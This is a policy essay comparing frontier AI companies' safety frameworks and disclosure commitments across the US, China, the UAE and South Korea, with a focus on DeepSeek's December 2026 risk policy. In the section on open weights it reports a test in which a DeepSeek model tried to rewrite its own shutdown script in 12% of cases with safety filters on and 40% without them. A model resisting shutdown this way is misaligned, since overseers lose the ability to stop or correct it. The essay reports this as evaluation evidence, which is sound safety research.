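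A separate reason for caution is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. Even without any bias in the scoring, a company that takes an organisation's advice is likely to score well, because its clauses will tend to match that organisation's idea of a good framework.

Separate criteria cover whether a company commits to sharing the results of capability tests, and with whom. Anthropic again scores highest, with 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft with 64% each and Google DeepMind with 43%. No company gets any credit for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic's current policy lets its outside reviewers criticise the company freely, but the study assessed an earlier version, 2.2, from May 2025.

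Other scores are now too high. Anthropic's 90% for sharing with industry and government was based partly on a promise to notify the US government, which it has since dropped. NAVER got 90% for how often it would test its models, its joint-highest score with board oversight, because its first framework included reviews every three months. Version 2.0 no longer includes them.

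## Why do the promises differ between countries?

A company's nationality explains less of the difference in promises than the list of published frameworks suggests. Anthropic and xAI are both American and face the same California law, yet Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, while xAI's framework relies heavily on the word "may". The Future of Life Institute gave xAI the same grade for information sharing as the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

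Chinese companies also differ from each other. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing its weights, but has no framework. DeepSeek had published no framework and little about severe risks until 3 December 2026, when it released a policy that resembles one.

American companies that signed the Seoul commitments are much more likely than non-Western signatories to have published a framework. Most of the cases fit more than one explanation for this difference.

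### DeepSeek's December 2026 policy

DeepSeek's policy is a useful test because it is so recent and because no company in China was known to have published anything like it. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will rate each new model separately in each area:

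| Level | How the model compares with others | Condition for releasing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Risk reduction, tests without safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as capable as the leading closed models | Committee approval and a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

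A model with mediocre overall scores could still be L3 for hacking. DeepSeek has set no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement to decide whether the margin is sufficient.

Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it released the model. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the records behind an L3 release as internal. Neither outlet reports a promise to notify a government.

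It is too early to know how DeepSeek will apply the policy. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will strictly follow their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

### Does filing with a regulator replace public promises?

Chinese developers already give the CAC far more information than the public sees, so they might regard public promises as unnecessary. Singer comes close to this view, arguing that Chinese companies have more explicit ties to the government than Western ones and that a ministry's backing gives even their voluntary commitments particular weight.

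Filing with the CAC doesn't seem to replace public promises. The tests required for filing cover the content of a model's answers, while American frameworks cover its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. G42 and NAVER don't promise to publish test results, even though they face no comparable registration. DeepSeek published its policy even though it was already on the CAC's register.

Developers may not find the system very satisfactory either. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba discussed the system's strengths and weaknesses, and describes it as opaque for developers. The article is a secondhand account on a cryptocurrency site.

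Filing rules seem to influence what companies publish about ordinary risks. DeepSeek has a public page on how its models work and how it trains them, which it says protects users' "right to know". The page is close to the summary of models and algorithms that the Chinese national standard requires. A similar requirement for dangerous-capability tests might well lead companies to publish pages about those tests too.

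The SemiAnalysis count can't show whether Chinese companies report severe risks privately. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, and only nine releases had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review. Companies could have tested the other models without publishing anything, so an outsider can't distinguish a company that gave the CAC a worrying result from one that never ran the test.

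Singer's other explanation, which he suggested in January 2025, is that red lines might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it embraced AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. If so, companies would make firmer promises when officials became more worried. That fits recent events, since the CAC warned about extreme loss of control in September 2026 and DeepSeek published a policy with red lines three months later.

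DeepSeek may also have wanted to get ahead of new rules. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning in July that regulation might soon change. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* likewise says Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks and benefits of open weights. DeepSeek's three levels would suit such a system.

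Voluntary promises have turned into rules before. Singer notes that working groups of the China AI Industry Alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Do US companies promise more because the law requires it?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents support this explanation, since both companies wrote a second framework to comply with new laws. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Comparing promises from before and after 2026 gives mixed results.

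| Company | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework since 2023; promise to notify the US government | Regular public Risk Reports; no promise to notify |
| OpenAI | Promise to release test results for major deployments | Same promise, plus a public changelog for its second framework |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim" to tell governments about unmitigated risks | Same clause |
| Meta | No promise to notify a government | Summaries of internal-use risks for the authorities |
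| xAI | Promise to share test results, which Grok 4's launch did not meet | No new framework by June |

The laws can't directly explain why American companies began making these promises, because all nine American frameworks on METR's list existed before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The companies may have wanted to influence or prevent future laws, or they may equally have been worried about their models. The timing doesn't show which, since either motive would have produced a framework in 2024 or 2025.

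The laws explain the newer, more precise clauses, such as OpenAI's 30-day deadline for explaining changes and Meta's summaries for the authorities, much better than the older ones. Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond what California requires, so legal pressure doesn't account for everything companies have added.

Legal duties might also have replaced some voluntary promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government. But it was rewriting its whole policy at the time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason.

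The Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from Mistral by June 2026, even though EU law applies to the company. Most reporting under the EU code goes to the AI Office, so a European company could tell its regulator a great deal while publishing little.

Law also doesn't explain the difference between G42 and NAVER. G42 is based in the UAE, which has no general AI law, yet it has capability thresholds and promises yearly outside reviews. NAVER has neither, even though South Korea has a general AI law.

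### Do companies far from the frontier see less to report?

A company whose models can't help anyone build a weapon has little reason to write rules for reporting models that can. But Stelling and colleagues suggested that it also has little to lose by writing them, since it may never have to follow them. A company behind the frontier could therefore disclose less than the leading companies even if it promises as much.

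G42 and Z.ai both fit this pattern. G42 has a detailed framework but has published no test results for severe risks. Z.ai began publishing hacking scores and delaying the release of its weights when, as Axios reported, its model was nearly as good at hacking as the American ones. DeepSeek has a rule that its checks become stricter as a model approaches the best competitors.

xAI doesn't fit, since it was near the frontier when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Being near the frontier gives a company something to report, but the company still has to decide to report it.

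The companies' own test results may also explain these Chinese cases. Officials became more worried as Chinese models improved, so a company that disclosed more in late 2026 might have been responding to its test results, to the regulator, or to both. A detailed policy from a Chinese company whose models were still far behind the frontier would be evidence for regulatory pressure, but there is no such case yet.

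NAVER allows a closer test of whether building services makes a company less interested in severe risks. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, links version 2.0 of the framework to NAVER's "On-Service AI" strategy of adding AI to its search, shopping, local services and content. Song Dae-seop, who leads NAVER's AI safety policy, said the challenge had expanded from making a single model safe to also combining several models safely in services that tens of millions of people use.

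The new framework comes with an internal review process, CHEC 2.0, in which NAVER considers the ethics and safety of a service from design to launch. NAVER had already used the process for AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June. Such a review is probably better at catching a misleading shopping recommendation than a test for loss of control.

NAVER kept its promises to users and dropped those about severe risks, as we would expect if a focus on services explains its promises. But NAVER also cites South Korea's AI Basic Act, which would encourage the same change because only the Act's rules for ordinary services are likely to apply to NAVER. We can't tell from the framework's text which reason mattered more. Comparing NAVER with a Korean company that builds near-frontier models under the same Act would help to separate the two reasons.

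A focus on services also justifies only part of the change. When NAVER uses another company's model, it can reasonably expect that company to have tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, but NAVER alone is responsible for testing its own HyperCLOVA X models.

### Are open weights a form of transparency?

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which some people regard as a form of transparency in itself. DeepSeek argues in its new policy that open weights improve transparency and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. On this view, a company has less need to publish its own test results because anyone can run the tests.

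ChinaTechNews reports that in November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model did so in 12% of cases with the provider's safety filters on and in 40% without them. The higher rate is the relevant one for people who download the model, because the filters don't come with the weights. Outsiders would find that rate much harder to measure if they could use the model only through a company's website.

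A developer could truthfully publish the 12% figure for its hosted service and still leave readers with far too favourable an impression of the weights. DeepSeek now promises to run its own tests without the filters before releasing any weights.

But many of the things that frameworks promise to disclose are facts about the company, and the weights don't contain those.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it from the weights? |
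|---|---|
| Can the model help with a cyberattack once its safeguards are off? | Yes, with enough skill and computing power |
| What data did the company train it on? | Only in small part |
| What did the company find in its own tests, and why did it release the model? | No |
| Does the company use a more dangerous model internally? | No |
| Has anyone misused the hosted service? | No |

Training data is a good example. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It said some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included them intentionally. This matters because American critics accuse Chinese developers of copying US models. Someone with V3's weights might find suspicious similarities to OpenAI's models, but couldn't tell from the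 weights whether DeepSeek had included the answers on purpose.

Companies also have reasons, largely unrelated to safety, to release weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese developers as prioritising efficient models that customers can adapt, with various strategies for making money from them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve users' views of China. The government has a similar interest. According to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Xi's main message to other countries is that China is the open partner that will help them build their own AI.

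Releasing a model's weights doesn't determine what a company promises or how much else it discloses. Mistral releases weights and had no published framework, but Meta published a framework in February 2025 and released the weights of Llama 4 two months later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found large differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards.

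DeepSeek's policy also shows a weakness in relying on open weights for transparency. If a future model is too dangerous to release openly, DeepSeek may offer it only through its website and API. The public would then not get the weights of the model it most needed to understand, and would have no guarantee of seeing DeepSeek's analysis instead.

### Help and pressure from outside

Outside organisations have clearly influenced some frameworks. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, says it wrote its framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR. This is the most likely reason that its framework resembles Anthropic's and, like many American frameworks, has thresholds, graded safeguards and outside reviews. The collaboration doesn't seem to have extended to publishing results.

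Concordia AI may have had a similar influence on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's new policy, which applies to its own models, refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, an advisory document that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab.

DeepSeek published the policy about a week after Concordia AI's shutdown test. It had probably started work well before the test, rather than in response to it, because a week is very little time to write a policy and create an ethics committee.

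China has had fewer organisations working on AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the Chinese AI safety field was far less mature than that of the US, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. China's new network of AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had no dedicated staff or budget.

In a comment on the article, a reader objected that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the separate Chinese commitments. Foreign observers may therefore overlook some of what companies publish in Chinese, although Concordia AI found the published practices rather generic.

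Ideas also travel from East to West. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October. If such contacts continue, it will become harder to attribute a clause to one country's approach.

Stock exchanges seem to matter much less. Alibaba and NAVER are both listed, but Alibaba has published no framework and NAVER has removed most of its clauses on severe risks. DeepSeek wrote its policy as a private company. Z.ai published its hacking scores after listing in Hong Kong, though the exchange's rules didn't require them.

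Investors may encourage companies to release models quickly. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* reported in June that Z.ai's share price had risen nearly 820% since its January listing. If managers see investors reward an open release, they have a financial reason to avoid long safety delays. Z.ai still delayed GLM-5.3, but only for two weeks.

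### Is it risky to publish a dangerous result?

When a Chinese company reports a dangerous ability, its critics in Washington can cite the report against it. The United States has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI firms, and Beijing has promised to retaliate, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Lawfare reports that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed Huawei's equipment from American networks. An annual defence bill also ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

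Some people in China see commercial motives behind such warnings. In October, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, advised companies to prefer Western models for cybersecurity. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites an unnamed Chinese expert who said her remarks partly reflected pressure from increasingly competitive Chinese models. The expert saw too little evidence to assume that Western models were safer. A developer that shares this view might expect rivals to use any alarming test result against it.

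Chinese companies could soon face risks at home as well. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Companies might then hesitate to publish details of their training or testing, even if the law was meant to stop theft.

American companies face political risks too, as Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of its best models in June showed. A week after the models returned, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy kept the Risk Reports and added a promise to disclose each redaction, which is some evidence that this kind of risk does not strongly discourage disclosure. But Anthropic had built much of its reputation on openness about risk, and a company without that reputation might react differently.

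G42 needs the US government's permission to buy advanced American chips. That gives it a good reason to publish a framework, which helps it look responsible, and a good reason not to announce that one of its models could help make a weapon. But G42 published its framework nine months before the US authorised the chips, and it may not have had an alarming result to hide.

Z.ai's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. It published high hacking scores despite the political pressure, which suggests that fear of American critics wasn't decisive, but those scores were also good advertising. It published nothing comparable on biology, and may have withheld a bad result or never run the tests.

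DeepSeek's promised model cards could help distinguish these two possibilities. The cards have to name the risks DeepSeek evaluated, so if one lists biology but gives no scores, readers will know that DeepSeek ran a test and chose not to publish the result.
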